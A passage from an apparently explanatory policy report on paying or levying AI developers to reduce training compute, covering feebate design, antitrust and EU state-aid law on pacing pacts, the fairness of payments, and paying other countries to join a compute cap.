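The authority also has to know the benchmark in advance. If it had guessed 1,400 million, it would have owed the example developer $200 million and collected only $41 million from the rival. France made this mistake in 2008, when it charged buyers of polluting cars and gave rebates to buyers of cleaner ones. Buyers switched faster than officials expected, and the scheme lost more than €200 million in its first year.

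Calculating the average after the year ends guarantees a balance, but it weakens the incentive. With n developers, an extra GPU-hour raises the average by 1/n, so the developer really pays only

t(1 − 1/n)

With two developers, the charge falls by half. The authority can avoid this by comparing each developer with the average of the others, and the payments still balance. The rival would then pay the example developer $241 million, twice as much as before.

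A single benchmark would also pay small companies far too much. A startup that used 10 million GPU-hours would collect about $1.3 billion because it does little research. Sweden avoids this problem with its tax on nitrogen oxides from large boilers, which began in 1992. It returns nearly all the money in proportion to the energy each plant produces, so a small plant gets a small refund. An AI authority could return its charges in proportion to the compute each company uses to serve customers, although companies would then have a reason to report research compute as compute for serving customers. It would be simpler to exclude companies below a certain size.

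### Why a private pact may be illegal

Developers could agree among themselves to use less compute, without the authority. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But some kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects.

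In October, Holland & Knight warned that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, which belongs in the second category if the agreement has no other purpose. A safety motive would then probably not make it legal. A court would see an agreement to jointly fund safety research very differently if each company still set its own pace of development, but that agreement wouldn't reduce anyone's compute.

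Two of the Supreme Court cases that the law firm cites show that a good motive is a weak defense. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument for assuming that competition itself was harmful, and a pact to slow AI rests on a similar assumption. In 1990 the court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants and had jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. Developers that jointly held out for a better price per GPU-hour would risk the same outcome.

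An AI developer paying a rival to use less training compute would resemble a drug company paying a competitor to delay a cheaper generic. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such drug company payments can break antitrust law even when they settle a patent dispute, and AI developers would not have a patent to justify theirs.

Existing safe harbours don't adequately protect a compute pact. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees research joint ventures a rule-of-reason analysis and can limit the damages they owe, though Holland & Knight describe this protection as only partial. The act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, as a compute pact would.

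Federal guidelines from 2000, since withdrawn, presumed that a research venture was lawful if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. They also considered harm unlikely if the partners had less than 20% of the market. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks the agencies to restore both tests. A compute pact would fail them, because it needs nearly every leading developer to join.

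Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, six days after the companies' leaders publicly agreed on the need to slow down. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to rivals agreeing to do so because customers would get less for their money. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* compares this with four carmakers agreeing not to make faster cars.

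Public statements of agreement are much weaker evidence than a signed contract, so the case may fail. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times their loss. If ten million subscribers paying $240 a year each lost 5% of that value, their total loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

### Exemptions and guidance

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig 2026). Senators had already sought a narrower exemption in this year's defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). OpenAI's Altman has said his company doesn't need to wait for an exemption to start making AI safer (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face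 antitrust lawsuit*).

Officials are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He means that the leading companies could use both to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and has offered to meet any laboratory that has a concern.

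Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose a statutory exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies can weigh safety against competition at all under the engineers' case.

Guidance is probably enough for companies that want to share information about attacks or dangerous model behaviour. It is weak protection for an agreement to cut compute, because it binds only the agency that issues it, and private plaintiffs could still sue (Mondaq). The agency can also withdraw it. The Justice Department revived its programme of advance guidance letters in July, then withdrew a letter from 1987 less than a month later (Lent and Schwartz 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Developers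 would be unwise to agree on a number of GPU-hours without legislation.

### A programme that each developer joins separately

A public payment programme avoids much of the problem because the developers make no promises to one another. The government publishes an offer, and each developer decides by itself whether to accept, as European dairy farmers did. The payment may also help directors justify the cut to shareholders, which matters because Holland & Knight list directors' duties among the other legal risks of pacing.

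An intermediary can help even without payments. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, suggests that developers pause related work whenever one company's model shows sufficiently dangerous abilities. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models and notifies the other developers when a model fails. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party could avoid some antitrust concerns.

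But separate contracts offer no protection if they are really parts of one deal. In 2015 an appeals court found that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, even though each had its own contract with Apple. This is a problem for the conditional bids described earlier, in which a developer accepts a lower price if its main rivals also slow down. A foundation that collected those bids could look like the organiser of a cartel. A government could run the same auction more safely if a statute authorised it and protected the bidders.

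The audit reports also need care, because they could help a cartel as well as inform the public. If each developer publishes its R&D compute every two weeks, rivals can see immediately whether anyone has used more than agreed. The auditor could instead give the exact figures to the funder and publish only totals or older data.

Companies may still jointly ask the government for a limit. US law generally protects joint lobbying, even when the result would restrict competition, and a cap that Congress imposes is not an agreement among competitors.

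### What EU law implies

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts agreements between companies, and it specifically mentions those that limit production, technical development or investment. A compute pact fits that description closely. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks that companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if the standards don't hinder newcomers or stop smaller rivals from expanding. The same reasoning would not cover agreements to limit output or protect incumbents.

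The article allows a restrictive agreement if its benefits are large enough, consumers get a fair share of them, and the companies still compete and restrict competition no more than necessary. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers with over 90% of European sales agree to stop making their least efficient machines. Buyers would save more on electricity than they paid for a better machine. AI developers would find it harder to quantify the benefit of a delay. The EU's current antitrust chief also thinks competition reduces the risks of AI (Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

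If an EU country pays selected developers, it must also follow state aid rules, which restrict public support that could distort competition. Governments can usually give a company up to €300,000 over three years without approval. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that amount would pay for a pause of less than an hour in the example developer's R&D.

The Commission normally has to approve any larger aid first. It asks whether the money changes what the company does and whether the amount is the minimum necessary, so additionality becomes a legal requirement. The example developer would receive $841 million for a cut that costs it $117 million, which would be hard to defend as the minimum. If a government pays without approval and the aid turns out to be illegal, the government has to recover the money with interest.

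A feebate can still fall under these rules, because EU courts can treat the proceeds of a compulsory levy as state money when the government controls them. State aid doesn't include payments from a foundation's own money, or payments that EU institutions make directly, without a member state deciding who receives them. Payments from the US government aren't state aid either, but since 2023 the Commission has had separate powers to investigate foreign subsidies that distort the European market.

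### Whether developers deserve the money

Opponents of payments object that the companies created the danger. A factory that poisons a river normally has to clean it up, and nobody pays the factory to stop. Paying AI developers assumes that they have a right to train dangerous models and that the public has to buy that right from them.

Paying such rich companies with public money would probably also be unpopular. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters in November's congressional elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also approved more than 40 measures to restrict data centres.

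Mistral, a smaller French developer, already accuses some incumbents of using the safety debate to strengthen their position, according to The Indian Express, and some American lawmakers share the concern (PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). A programme that pays only companies that already train large models would add to that concern. But if the programme were open to everyone, a company could announce a huge training cluster and ask for money not to use it, much as the Russian plants made extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it.

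Supporters reply that payments can start now. A foundation can pay any developer that agrees, while a cap needs the support of Congress and of a president who has promised not to limit AI. Companies that accept a payment also have less reason to fight the programme in court or hide their chips. Without payment, a developer that slows down bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit, including rivals that didn't slow down.

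Britain faced an extreme version of this dispute in 1833, when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The money helped get the law through a Parliament in which the owners had many allies, but the payment was unjust, and the enslaved people received nothing.

The supporters' argument about costs is reasonable, but it justifies only $117 million of the example developer's $841 million. A funder can reduce the excess by negotiating or paying less for the first hours of a cut than for later ones. A feebate addresses more of the objection because the money comes from developers that keep training, not from taxpayers.

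### Paying another country to join

Governments can't force a powerful country to join a cap, but they might be able to pay it. Let L be what the country expects to lose by joining, and G the value to it of the restraint that others will show only if it joins. It needs a payment of at least

L − G

If L is $20 billion a year and G is $15 billion, a payment of $5 billion a year is enough. If the other countries would slow down anyway, G is zero and the price rises to $20 billion. The members should therefore make some of their own restraint depend on the country's decision, as long as they are willing to drop that restraint if it refuses.

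Payments of this kind have worked for refrigerants. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, richer countries have put more than $4 billion into a fund that covers poorer countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals that damage it. The comparison with AI is limited, because substitutes for those chemicals were available and no country expected to gain global dominance by making more of them.

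North Korea is a more worrying precedent. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors. Inspectors confirmed the freeze at the main site. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and the deal collapsed. Four years later North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The agreement did delay the plutonium programme for eight years, which may have justified the cost of the oil. Anyone paying a country to limit AI training would have the same difficulty detecting hidden data centres and algorithm research, and should pay in small instalments after each inspection so that a country that cheats loses future income.

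China would be very hard to persuade with money. It can afford its own AI programme, and if its leaders believe that AI will decide which country is strongest, L is enormous. Chinese state media also objected to Amodei's plan because China had no part in drafting it. China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that a framework without China "is not quite global". Beijing would probably find an equal role in writing the rules, along with matching cuts by the United States, more persuasive than cash.

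The United States could also offer chips that China may use only to serve customers at monitored sites. But Crowell & Moring expects that Congress could tighten limits on chip exports before its new members arrive. And if China left the agreement, the United States would have trouble getting back chips already in China.

Payment is more likely to work with a country that hosts large data centres but has no leading developer, because such a country loses mainly rent. If it hosted 100,000 H100-equivalents and agreed to switch them all off, replacing the rent at $2.74 per GPU-hour would cost about $2.4 billion a year. It would cost much less if the chips could keep serving customers. The offer should cover only chips already in place when talks began, or other countries will build data centres to be paid for closing them.
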